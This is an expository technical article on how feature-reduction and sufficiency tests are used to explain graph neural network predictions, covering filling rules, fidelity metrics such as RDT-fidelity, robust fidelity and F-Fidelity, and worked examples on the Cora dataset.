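# Sufficiency of feature subsets for explaining graph neural network predictions

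## Graph neural networks and the feature-reduction test

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite each other or atoms that share a bond. Its input is a graph, made up of nodes (the papers or atoms) and edges (the links), together with a list of numbers for each node. These numbers, called node features, describe the node on its own. The model uses the graph and the features to predict a label for one node or for the whole graph.

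A trained graph neural network (GNN) outputs a label but no reasons for it. A feature-reduction test is one way to look for those reasons. The tester keeps a small part of the input, removes or replaces the rest, and checks whether the model still predicts the same label. If it does, researchers call the retained part sufficient, and many offer it as the explanation of the prediction. Whether it does explain the prediction is less clear, and depends a good deal on easily overlooked details of the test.

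Much of the work in this area uses Cora, a set of 2,708 computer-science papers. Kipf and Welling (2016) used it in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* to test the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the standard GNNs. They report 5,429 citation links, 1,433 features per paper and 7 classes. The classes are research topics, which *TAGLAS* (2024), an atlas of graph datasets, lists as theory, reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, case-based reasoning and rule learning. Each feature stands for one word and equals 1 if the paper contains that word and 0 otherwise.

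*Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that Cora's vocabulary consists of word stems that occur at least ten times in the collection. It also reports that 61.8% of the papers labeled "reinforcement learning" contain both of those words, and that 42.3% of all the papers have at least part of their own label among their features. A handful of words could therefore quite plausibly be enough to identify many of Cora's labels. These figures describe the data, though, and a trained model may rely on entirely different words.

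### Message passing and the computation graph

A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node collects information from its neighbours and updates its own list of numbers. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models fit one general scheme, which they called message passing:

$$m_v^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_\ell\big(h_v^{(\ell)}, h_u^{(\ell)}, e_{uv}\big)$$

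$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = U_\ell\big(h_v^{(\ell)}, m_v^{(\ell+1)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $v$ after $\ell$ layers, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ is any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M_\ell$ turns each neighbour's numbers into a message, and $U_\ell$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's current numbers. The model labels a node using its final numbers, and labels a whole graph by first pooling the final numbers of all the nodes.

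In a GCN, the message is the neighbour's list of numbers, scaled down by a factor that depends on how many neighbours the two nodes have. Each node also counts as a neighbour of itself. The update multiplies the sum of the messages by a matrix of learned weights and, between layers, sets negative values to zero.

Each layer of a graph neural network (GNN) carries information along one edge. The GCN that Kipf and Welling trained on Cora has two layers, so its label for a paper depends only on that paper and the papers within two citation links of it. This neighbourhood is the computation graph. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) observed in *GNNExplainer* that the computation graph contains all the information behind a prediction, so the search for an explanation can ignore the rest of the graph. They built the first general explanation method for GNNs on this observation.

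The computation graph also complicates the search, because the word "neural" enters the prediction once for every paper in the neighbourhood. A paper's predicted label may also depend more on its neighbours' words than on its own.

A model small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. Take three papers, each with a citation link to the other two. All three have the same features: neural = 1, network = 1, gene = 0. The model has one layer, which averages each feature over the three nodes. (This is what a GCN layer does on a triangle, without the learned weights: the scaling factor comes to exactly one third.) The model then computes

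score = neural + network − 2 × gene − 0.5

from the averages, and outputs "machine learning" if the score is above 0 and "other" if it is not.

| Input | neural | network | gene | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | machine learning |
| Only "neural" kept, rest zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | machine learning |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | other |

### The test in four steps

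The middle row of the table is a feature-reduction test that the word "neural" passes. In general the test runs as follows.

1. Choose the subset to retain. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, for instance, rank the features for each class and keep the top 20, which on Cora is 1.4% of the vocabulary.
2. Fill in the rest. The model expects a number in every position, so the tester cannot simply leave a gap. Zero is the easiest choice, and for word features it has a natural meaning, that the word is absent. Others use averages or random values, and the outcome can depend on which.
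3. Run the same model on the altered input, with all its learned weights unchanged.
4. Compare the new prediction with the original one. The comparison may look only at the label, or at how far the predicted probability has moved.

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) use the simplest version of the test in *ZORRO*. Their validity score is 1 if the predicted label stays the same when every feature outside the subset is set to zero, and 0 if it changes.

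The last row of the table is a control. Because the all-zero input gets the label "other", the middle row must keep the label "machine learning" because of the word "neural". If the all-zero input had also been labeled "machine learning", any subset with a score above zero would have passed, including the empty one. The empty subset can also preserve the label in real models. When Funke and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen nodes of Cora on a GCN, it kept the original label for 22% of them.

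Step 1 is ambiguous about what counts as a feature. A graph's features form a table with a row for each node and a column for each feature. Keeping "neural" can mean keeping the whole column, so that the word stays at its true value in every paper, or keeping a single entry, the word in one paper. The table above assumes that whole columns are kept. If the tester keeps "neural" at only one of the three nodes and sets the other eight entries to zero, the average falls to 1/3, the score is about −0.17, and the label changes. If the tester keeps it at two nodes, the average is 2/3, the score is about 0.17, and the label stays the same. So the smallest sufficient subset has one member if the tester counts columns and two if the tester counts entries. On the whole of Cora, the tester would choose from 1,433 columns or about 3.9 million entries.

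Methods differ in how they select features from the node table. The feature selector of Ying and colleagues keeps or drops a column for all the nodes in the explanation at once. Funke and colleagues choose a set of features and a set of nodes, and keep the entries where the two cross. PyTorch Geometric, a common GNN library, has an explanation module, *torch_geometric.explain*, in which a mask over the node table can have one value per node, one per feature, or one per entry. The last two options are called "common_attributes" and "attributes", and the documentation's wording makes them easy to confuse. The library's test code, in Debian's *conftest.py*, shows that "common_attributes" is a single row shared by all nodes, while "attributes" has a separate value for each node and feature. Anyone who compares the sizes of two published explanations needs to know which of these was counted in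 each.

### Sufficiency, necessity and the appeal of small subsets

A retained subset is sufficient to the degree that the prediction stays the same when only that subset is held fixed. It is necessary to the degree that the prediction changes when the subset is removed or altered and the rest stays in place. In the three-node example, "neural" is sufficient but not necessary, because setting it to zero while keeping "network" gives a score of 0.5 and the label is still "machine learning". The two words together are sufficient, and removing both changes the label.

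Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, treat an explanation as faithful to the model insofar as it is both sufficient and necessary, and point out that there is a trade-off between the two. A larger subset tends to be more sufficient, because less of the input can vary, but less necessary, because it is more likely to contain elements that make no difference when they change.

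Terms and tests vary between papers. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses "comprehensiveness" for the damage from removing the most important features and "sufficiency" for the damage from keeping only those features, so a lower sufficiency score is better. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) samples subgraphs that contain the explanation plus some of the surrounding graph, rather than keeping only the explanation, and checks whether the label stays the same in each.

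The full input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not show which features matter. Small sufficient subsets are more useful because people can understand them. A person can read and judge the claim that the model needs only four particular words, but cannot take in 1,433 words for each of several dozen papers as a reason for a label. Anyone with access to the model can also test the claim by running it, without knowing how it works internally. If the four words turn out to be an author's name or an artifact of how the dataset was built, the user has learned something useful about the model.

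*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) adds an argument for testing sufficiency rather than necessity. Methods that look for a small set of features whose removal changes the decision can select adversarial artifacts, which are odd combinations of features that happen to disrupt the model and are hard to interpret. A sufficient subset, by contrast, has to produce the decision by itself. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficient subset points to information in the input but doesn't summarise what the model does with it.

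### Choosing features for a model and testing a finished one

The feature-reduction test is easy to confuse with feature selection, an older practice in statistics and machine learning. In feature selection, an analyst looks for variables that help build a good predictor and leaves the others out of the model, which produces one list for the whole dataset. The feature-reduction test instead starts from an existing predictor that has learned weights for all 1,433 words.

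*Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks* (Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra, 2025) describes a method for selecting features while a GNN trains. At intervals, the method shuffles each feature's values among the nodes, measures how much performance on held-out data suffers, and drops the features whose shuffling does little harm. The finished model has therefore adapted to their absence. If the words "neural" and "network" always occur together, selection could discard either without hurting performance, even though a model trained on both might rely heavily on the discarded one. A variant that trains a new model on the retained subset falls between selecting features and explaining the original model, and the new model may not work like the original.

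PyTorch Geometric makes a related distinction. The user must choose between explaining the "model", where the target is the model's own output, and explaining the "phenomenon", where the target is the true label. A sufficiency test in the sense above concerns the model, so it can succeed even when the prediction is wrong.

Navarro and colleagues also show why a feature's usefulness on a graph is hard to judge from the feature alone. On Photo, a graph of Amazon products, a GNN with the true features and edges reached 94.0% accuracy. A GNN with the true edges but random noise in place of every feature reached 89.9%, slightly more than the 88.7% reached by an ordinary neural network with the true features but no graph. They also derive an error bound for GCNs which suggests that edges can make a feature important or unimportant regardless of how useful it would be without them. A test that varies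 only the node features leaves all the edges in place, so a pass doesn't show how much the edges contributed.

### Origins outside graphs

The idea of a short, sufficient piece of input came to GNNs from work on text and other data. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed justifying each prediction with a "rationale", a short selection of words that yields nearly the same prediction as the full text. Using beer reviews, they jointly trained a generator network that picks words and an encoder network that predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. Training penalised long or scattered selections. For ratings of appearance, about 96% of the words their best generator picked were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a baseline that used attention weights. The method trains a new model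 to predict from a sufficient subset rather than testing whether a subset is sufficient for an existing model.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, turned to models that someone has already trained, and introduced the term "instancewise feature selection". The retained features may differ from one input to the next. For each input their method picks the $k$ features that carry the most information about the model's output. An exact calculation is out of reach, so they train a second network to imitate the model on inputs with zeros in the unselected positions. This departs from step 3 of the test, because the network that judges the subset is not the original model. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) states the general goal compactly. For input $i$, find a minimal set $S$ such that

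$$F(y \mid x_S = x_S^{(i)}) = F(y \mid x = x^{(i)})$$

The distribution over labels given only the features in $S$ should equal the distribution given all the features. $F$ may describe either the trained model or the population the data came from, which is again the choice between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon.

The earlier method most similar to the test on GNNs is the sufficient input subset of Carter and colleagues. Their model outputs a number $f(x)$ and makes a decision when that number reaches a threshold $\tau$. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set $S$ for which the original model still gives $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $x_S$ keeps the true values in $S$ and masks everything else, by default with each feature's average. If the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, the method returns nothing, which avoids the problem of the empty subset. After finding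 one subset, the method masks it and searches again, until the remaining features no longer reach the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate subsets, each enough for the model to predict a positive rating for aroma. Applied to the columns of the three-node example, with zeros as the mask, the procedure would return "neural" and "network" as two separate subsets and then stop, because "gene" alone scores −0.5.

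This scheme needs some changes to work on graphs. When the input is a review, the candidates for removal are its words, but for a node in a graph they include the features of every node in the computation graph, and possibly the nodes and edges as well. Funke and colleagues say this is why instance-wise selection does not carry over directly, and it is also why their explanations name the nodes that matter along with the words.

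## What replaces the removed features

The rule for filling in the removed features determines which claim about the model the tester is checking, and a subset that passes with one rule can fail with another.

### Zeros and averages

Removed features are usually set to zero. With word features, zero-filling tests whether the model would give the same label to papers that contained only the retained words. The validity score of Funke and colleagues measures this.

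Replacing removed features with zero is a problem because zero is also a value, and a model can learn from a word's absence as well as its presence. Funke and colleagues point to datasets in which zero has a special meaning or is not allowed. (For instance, an electric charge of zero describes a neutral atom, not an atom of unknown charge.) They also mention models that pool nodes by taking the minimum, where a single zero can determine the result.

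Some testers replace each removed feature with its average, as Carter and colleagues do by default. This tests whether the retained features are enough to produce the label when the others have typical values. For word features, the resulting input is unrealistic because a word is either in a paper or not, while its average is usually a fraction. In the three-node example, the model computes neural + network − 2 × gene − 0.5 and predicts "machine learning" if the score is above 0. If each word occurs in half of all papers, keeping "neural" and setting the other two words to 0.5 gives a score of exactly 0, so the label changes to "other". Setting them to zero instead gave a score of 0.5 and left the label unchanged.

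The result also depends on which papers are averaged. Over the three papers, the averages are 1, 1 and 0, which are the true values, so every subset passes, even the empty one. On Cora, each word's average is small, but the 1,433 averages add up to the number of words in an average paper, so filling with them gives the model a blend of all the papers rather than the papers with no words that it gets from zero filling.

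### Random values

Replacing the removed features with random values tests the stronger claim that the label stays the same whatever values those features take. Funke and colleagues argue that "irrelevant" should mean that a feature's value does not matter, which is different from the feature being missing.

In the example, suppose the tester keeps "neural" and sets "network" and "gene" each to 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a word's value the same at all three nodes. This gives four equally likely inputs.

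| network | gene | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | machine learning |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | machine learning |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | other |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | other |

The label stays the same in 2 of the 4 cases and changes whenever "gene" appears. If the tester also keeps "gene" at its true value of 0, the label stays the same in all 4. So the label depends partly on the absence of "gene". Zero filling hides this because it gives "gene" its true value while counting the word as removed. It does the same to every absent word in Cora.

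The choice between zero filling and random filling can even change which word is better to keep. Keeping only "gene" = 0 changes the label under zero filling, with a score of −0.5, but preserves it in 3 of the 4 random fillings. Keeping only "neural" preserves the label under zero filling, but in only 2 of the 4 random fillings.

A rule that fills in random values must also specify their distribution. If "gene" occurs in 1% of papers and the tester draws values at that rate, "neural" alone keeps the label 99% of the time, and the role of "gene" almost disappears again. Funke and colleagues describe their rule both as a choice from a feature's possible values and as a draw from that feature's distribution in the dataset. For a word found in 1% of papers, the chance of filling in a 1 would be 1/2 under the first description, if all values are equally likely, and 1/100 under the second. Equal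 odds would also put about 700 of Cora's 1,433 words into every filled paper.

On a graph, replacement values can be drawn once per word or separately for each node. In the example, separate draws leave the probability that the label stays the same at 1/2 when only "neural" is kept, but raise it from 1/2 to 7/8 when "neural" and "network" are both kept. It rises because the model averages over the nodes, so "gene" now has to appear in all three papers to change the label. Independent noise tends to cancel out across neighbours, so a random test on a GNN is easier to pass than it looks.

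### RDT-fidelity and stability

Funke and colleagues turn random filling into a score that they call RDT-fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how far a sender can compress a signal before the receiver's reconstruction becomes too inaccurate. The retained subset plays the part of the compressed signal. For a subset $S$, the altered input is

$$Y_S = X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M)$$

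where $X$ is the table of true features, $M$ has a 1 for every retained entry and a 0 elsewhere, $Z$ holds the random values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $\Phi$ is the label that the model predicts, the RDT-fidelity of $S$ is

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = P\big(\Phi(Y_S) = \Phi(X)\big)$$

This is the probability that the label stays the same when the removed features are filled in at random. With equal odds and one draw per word, it is 0.5 if only "neural" is kept and 1 if both "neural" and "gene" are kept.

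Funke and colleagues also want explanations to be stable, meaning that validity should not vary much from one filling to the next. They define stability as $1/(1 + \mathrm{Var}(V))$, where $V$ is 1 if the label survives a filling and 0 if it does not. Call the RDT-fidelity $p$. Then $V$ has mean $p$, and because $V^2 = V$, the mean of $V^2$ is also $p$. The variance is therefore $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$, and

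$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

Stability is lowest, at 0.8, when $p$ is one half, and it reaches 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. A subset that never preserves the label is therefore perfectly stable. One that preserves it in 15% of fillings scores 0.89, higher than the 0.83 for one that preserves it in 71%. Funke and colleagues recognise the problem and report only RDT-fidelity, since stability and RDT-fidelity rise together when $p$ is above one half.

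In practice they estimate RDT-fidelity from 100 random fillings. The number of fillings matters most when a method also uses the estimate to choose the subset. When they ran their own search on Cora with 10 fillings per candidate and a target of 0.85, the chosen subsets scored only 0.80 on a fresh measurement with 100 fillings. With so few fillings, some candidates reach the target by luck, and a search tends to pick those.

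### How the two scores compare

Funke and colleagues compared validity and RDT-fidelity for four kinds of GNN, using 300 randomly chosen nodes from each of the citation datasets Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The averages for a GCN on Cora were as follows.

| Explanation | Validity | RDT-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 0.26 | 0.15 |
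| Empty | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Zorro, target 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Zorro, target 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Ying and colleagues developed GNNExplainer. PGM-Explainer selects nodes by fitting a simpler probabilistic model to the prediction, and the gradient method scores each input by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output. Zorro, the paper's own method, adds features and nodes until RDT-fidelity reaches the target, so its high scores in the last column are expected.

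GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer tie on validity, but their scores differ by 13 points when the removed features are filled at random. The gradient method barely beats the baseline of an empty explanation on validity and ties with it on RDT-fidelity, so these results are not evidence that its explanations preserve the prediction.

Part of GNNExplainer's gap comes from its soft mask rather than from the filling rule. The mask gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, so a feature with weight 0.5 enters the formula above as half true value and half noise. When Funke and colleagues kept the top half of the mask at full value and dropped the rest, validity stayed at 0.89 and RDT-fidelity rose to 0.86. With the top 30%, validity was 0.80 and RDT-fidelity was 0.72. However, the top half of Cora's vocabulary is more than 700 words, while Zorro typically needed about 7 to reach its lower target.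 The gradient method gained even more from this conversion to a hard mask, reaching an RDT-fidelity of 0.89 with the top half. For soft masks, then, the figures in the table depend as much on how the mask is handled as on how the features are ranked.

The empty explanation has its highest validity on PubMed, which has only three classes. Its validity there was 0.49 with a graph attention network (GAT), 0.50 with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), and 0.36 and 0.37 with the other two models. Setting every feature to zero thus preserved half of the GIN's predictions, so a validity of 0.5 on PubMed is no evidence for an explanation, although it would be some evidence on Cora. Under random filling, the empty explanation's validity was close to one divided by the number of classes in most cases, roughly as expected if the label of a random input is unrelated to the original label.

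Filling the removed features with random values sometimes gives a higher score than setting them to zero. On CiteSeer with a GIN, the empty explanation had a validity of 0.08 and an RDT-fidelity of 0.26. With the lower target, Zorro's subsets for the same model reached an RDT-fidelity of 0.87 but a validity of only 0.77. All zeros is one possible filling, and it seems to be an unusual one for this model. A subset can preserve the prediction under most random fillings but not under all zeros, so a high RDT-fidelity does not guarantee validity either.

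### Deleting and shuffling parts of the graph

A tester can delete nodes and edges, but not a single word feature. After a deletion, the model makes its prediction on a smaller graph. Setting a node's features to zero is different, because the node still counts as a neighbour and pulls the neighbourhood average towards zero.

In the three-node example, whether the same retained entry preserves the label depends on how the tester removes everything else. Keeping "neural" at one node and setting everything else to zero did not preserve the label. If the tester deletes the other two nodes instead, the remaining node averages only over itself, the score is 0.5, and the label stays the same.

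Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, instead keep the edges and shuffle the features of the masked nodes within the graph. They average the model's probabilities over ten shuffles. This tests whether it matters which node carries which features. Shuffling produces realistic individual values, but the graph as a whole can keep much of its original content. In the three-node example, all the nodes are identical, so shuffling changes nothing and every explanation passes.

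Common metrics differ in which of these changes they allow. According to Azzolin and colleagues, one sets all irrelevant features to zero, another also deletes all irrelevant edges, a third deletes a random part of those edges, and a fourth multiplies the irrelevant elements by their relevance scores. They prove that for some models and graphs, changing the rule can move an explanation's sufficiency score across its whole range. For example, if the explanation keeps only "neural", the label always stays the same when the tester sets "gene" to 0 and always changes when the tester sets it to 1.

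Azzolin and colleagues also measured how much the filling rule matters in practice, using three GNNs that produce their own explanations and a synthetic dataset called Motif2. One rule replaced everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph and also removed random edges. The other only removed random edges. On test graphs similar to the training data, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 under the first rule, while GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82 under the second. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the change in ranking is weak evidence by itself. The proof is the better reason to distrust a sufficiency score reported without its filling rule. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a bank that certifies its explanations of loan decisions as faithful should have to disclose how it altered the inputs.

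### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these rules can produce inputs that look nothing like the model's training data, which researchers call the out-of-distribution problem. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate it with MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. For many of the molecules that do, the accepted explanation is a nitro group (NO₂), which has just two edges. To test whether this group is sufficient, the tester deletes the rest of the molecule and gives the model the two-edge fragment. Because the model learned from whole molecules, its training did not determine what it should do with a fragment.

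The label may change because the explanation is missing something, or only because the model is reacting to an odd input. The label can also stay the same when the explanation is insufficient, if the model happens to assign odd inputs to that class. The scores of the empty explanation show that this second problem is common. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that standard fidelity scores sometimes rank completely random explanations above explanations that match the known answer.

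Random draws from the data do not solve this, because they make each value plausible by itself but do not preserve which words occur together or which papers cite each other. Ideally, a tester would compare realistic graphs that all contain the explanation and differ elsewhere. The definition in the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues comes close to this. It requires that, given that a graph contains the explanation, the rest of the graph provide almost no further information about the model's output. Computing this requires the probability of every possible graph, which nobody has for real data, so Zheng and colleagues look for a workable substitute.

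Training a new model on reduced inputs would bring such inputs into the training distribution, but Zheng and colleagues rule this out because testers usually have to treat the model as a black box that they cannot retrain.

### Robust fidelity

Their substitute is to remove less. Instead of deleting everything outside the explanation, the tester deletes a random fraction $\alpha^-$ of it, runs the original model, and repeats this with new random choices. Zheng and colleagues give the formula in *F-Fidelity*:

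$$RFid^- = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \Big[ \mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f(x_i)\big) - P\big(y_i = f(\chi^-(x_i))\big) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of test inputs, $y_i$ is the true label of input $x_i$, $f$ is the model, and $\chi^-$ is the random partial deletion. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the original prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The score is the average loss of accuracy, so lower is better. When $\alpha^- = 1$, the tester deletes everything outside the explanation, and the formula gives ordinary fidelity-minus.

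Suppose a molecule has 20 bonds and the model classifies it as mutagenic only when both bonds of the nitro group are present. The ordinary test of a two-bond explanation deletes the other 18 bonds. With $\alpha^- = 0.1$, the tester deletes only 2 of the 18 (1.8, rounded up), and the model receives something close to a normal molecule.

Partial deletion is a weaker test than full deletion. In this example, the correct explanation preserves the label every time, but a wrong explanation made of two bonds elsewhere in the molecule also preserves it whenever both nitro bonds are kept, which happens 78% of the time. Under full deletion, with a model that handled fragments perfectly, the correct explanation would preserve the label 100% of the time and the wrong one 0%. Partial deletion can still rank explanations if the tester repeats it often enough, but a high rate of label preservation no longer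 shows that an explanation could produce the label by itself.

Zheng and colleagues show analytically that robust fidelity withstands distribution shift in a wide range of situations. They also found that it agreed with gold-standard measures of explanation quality better than the older metrics did, on both synthetic and real datasets. The method assumes that the model behaves reliably on slightly altered graphs. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng and colleagues doubt this because some models produce unreliable outputs even after a small change. Also, when the explanation is small, removing a fixed fraction of the rest of the graph can still remove much of the input, so the altered graph may be unfamiliar to the model.

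### F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity, short for fine-tuned fidelity, deals with both problems by getting a model used to missing input before the test begins.

1. Fine-tune the model on training examples from which a random mask removes up to a fraction $\beta$ of the elements. The masks are the same whichever explanation method is under test.
2. Remove random elements from outside the explanation, as in robust fidelity, but never more than the fine-tuning did. If the input has $n$ elements and the explanation $s$, the fraction removed is

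$$\alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}}, \; \frac{\beta n}{n - s}\right)$$

3. Run the fine-tuned model and compute the score as before.

For the molecule with 20 bonds, setting $\alpha^-_{\text{orig}}$ to 0.5 would delete 9 bonds under robust fidelity. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cap reduces this to 2.

F-Fidelity also prevents label leakage by fine-tuning the model with the same random masks for every explanation method. If the model were trained on inputs that an explanation method had already reduced, it could learn to predict the class from the pattern of removed features. F-Fidelity needs only one round of fine-tuning, instead of a separate retraining for each method.

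Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by degrading good explanation methods with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics. Their experiments covered images, time series and text but not graphs, where removing one edge can cut off a whole region, so the result may not carry over fully to graphs.

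F-Fidelity's main assumption is that the fine-tuned model still works like the original, but it may not. Fine-tuning with missing words encourages the model to spread its reliance over several words that carry the same information. If the original model depended on "neural" alone and the fine-tuned one has learned to use "network" when "neural" is missing, then "network" could pass a test that it would fail on the original. F-Fidelity also requires access to the model's weights, which robust fidelity was designed to avoid.

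*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes how to avoid the mismatch for text by fine-tuning the model that people will use instead of a stand-in. With RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, this caused no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were now in distribution. The developer has to do this before releasing the model, so it doesn't help with a GNN that is already in use.

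### Sampling graphs around the explanation

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* reviews how 19 earlier papers evaluated their explanations. By its count, 16 measured sufficiency, and only two, the papers on Zorro and robust fidelity, accounted for the out-of-distribution problem.

The paper's AIM framework runs the original model on sampled subgraphs. Each subgraph contains the explanation, each remaining node with probability 0.5, and every edge between the included nodes. The score is the share of subgraphs that the model gives the original label. Because the score depends only on labels, testers can use it to compare models whose probabilities may not be on the same scale.

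AIM assumes that these samples are close enough to the training data, though its stated aim is only to reduce the problem. An edge between two nodes outside the explanation remains only if both nodes do, which happens a quarter of the time. A sampled molecule would therefore usually be in pieces. It is closer to the training data than the explanation alone, but much further from it than a molecule that has lost 2 of its 20 bonds.

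The scores are also partly circular. Explanation methods give each node an importance value, and the tester needs a threshold to turn these values into a subset. Where a dataset has known correct explanations, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* chooses the threshold that matches them best. Elsewhere it chooses the threshold that maximises the sum of the sufficiency and necessity scores, and then reports those scores among its results. Moving the threshold by 0.1 in either direction made no statistically significant difference in the two models it checked, so the effect may be small. In the main comparison, a network that classifies graphs by their similarity to learned prototypes did better on sufficiency and necessity than networks that compare graphs with learned filters, although its explanations were less robust to small changes in the input.

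Robust fidelity, F-Fidelity and AIM only remove input, so they cannot detect the role of "gene" in the three-node example. As long as "neural" stays, deleting other words or nodes never changes the original model's label, so robust fidelity and AIM would both give "neural" a perfect score. A tester has to add an absent word to find out whether it matters. One fairly realistic way is to take the remaining words from another paper, much as Azzolin and colleagues do with parts of graphs, though the retained and borrowed words may never occur together in a real paper.

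## How preservation of the prediction is scored

The last step of the test compares the model's output for the full input with its output for the altered input. The tester can compare only the labels, the probability of the original label, or the probabilities of all classes. The same subset can get quite different scores depending on which of these is compared.

### Labels and probabilities

Let $X$ be the full input and $X_S$ the input after the tester keeps the subset $S$ and fills in the rest. $\Phi(X)$ is the predicted label, and $p_c(X)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, where $c$ is always the label predicted for the full input. Label agreement is the share of the test inputs $D$ whose label survives:

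$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(X_S) = \Phi(X)\big]$$

Funke and colleagues define validity as label agreement with zero filling, and RDT-fidelity as label agreement averaged over random fillings. Label-based fidelity-minus is 1 minus label agreement, so lower is better.

The probability-based version, which Feng and colleagues use, measures how much probability the original label loses:

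$$\text{fidelity-minus} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} \big[p_c(X) - p_c(X_S)\big]$$

Unfaithfulness compares the probabilities of all the classes. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give it as

$$\mathcal{U} = 1 - \exp\big(-D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{P_{S,k}}$$

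where $P$ and $P_S$ are the lists of class probabilities for the full and the altered input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two lists are identical and has no upper limit, so the exponential squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

These formulas use probabilities, so the three-node model's score must first be converted to one. The logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, converts a score of 1.5 to a probability of 0.82 for "machine learning". The results with zero filling are as follows.

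| Words kept | Probability | Label-based fidelity-minus | Probability-based fidelity-minus | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neural, network | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neural | 0.62 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| none | 0.38 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Keeping only "neural" is perfect by the first score, with a loss of about 0.20 by the second and 0.09 by the third. The three scores rank the subsets in compatible orders, but a value of 0.3 means something different in each column.

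Most users act on the predicted label, but checking only whether the label stays the same is a coarse measure. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 incurs no penalty because the label doesn't change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 incurs the full penalty. Probabilities are also insensitive to changes when the model is very confident. If the logit drops from 10 to 5, half of the evidence is gone, but the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993.

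With more than two classes, the probability of the original label can stay the same while the other probabilities change. Suppose a model gives a paper probabilities of 0.5 for theory, 0.4 for neural networks and 0.1 for genetic algorithms, and altering the input swaps the last two. Both versions of fidelity-minus are then 0, but unfaithfulness is 0.34, about as high as for the empty subset in the table.

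Feng and colleagues subtract the average probability over their ten shuffles from the original probability, without taking absolute values, so increases and decreases can cancel. If the original probability is 0.8 and two shuffles give 0.6 and 1.0, the average loss is 0, although each shuffle moved the prediction by 0.2. Losses on one graph can also cancel gains on another.

Some formulas, including the version of robust fidelity above, use the true label instead of the predicted one. If the model misclassifies an input and the alteration corrects the prediction, that input contributes −1, which counts as better than leaving the prediction unchanged. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing only graphs that the model classifies correctly.

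### Soft masks and fixed budgets

The probability of sufficiency is label agreement for soft masks. The tester multiplies the features by their relevance scores $M$ and checks the label:

$$PS = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(X \odot M) = \Phi(X)\big]$$

An uninformative mask can pass this test. In the three-node example, a mask that gives every word a weight of 0.3 yields a score of 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the predicted label stays the same even though the mask does not distinguish between the words.

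A fixed budget avoids this by forcing a choice. The tester ranks the elements, keeps the top $K$ at their true values, and measures the loss. If $S_K$ is the set of the top $K$ elements and the loss is in probability, the sufficiency score at that budget is

$$\text{SUFF}(K) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} \big[p_c(X) - p_c(X_{S_K})\big]$$

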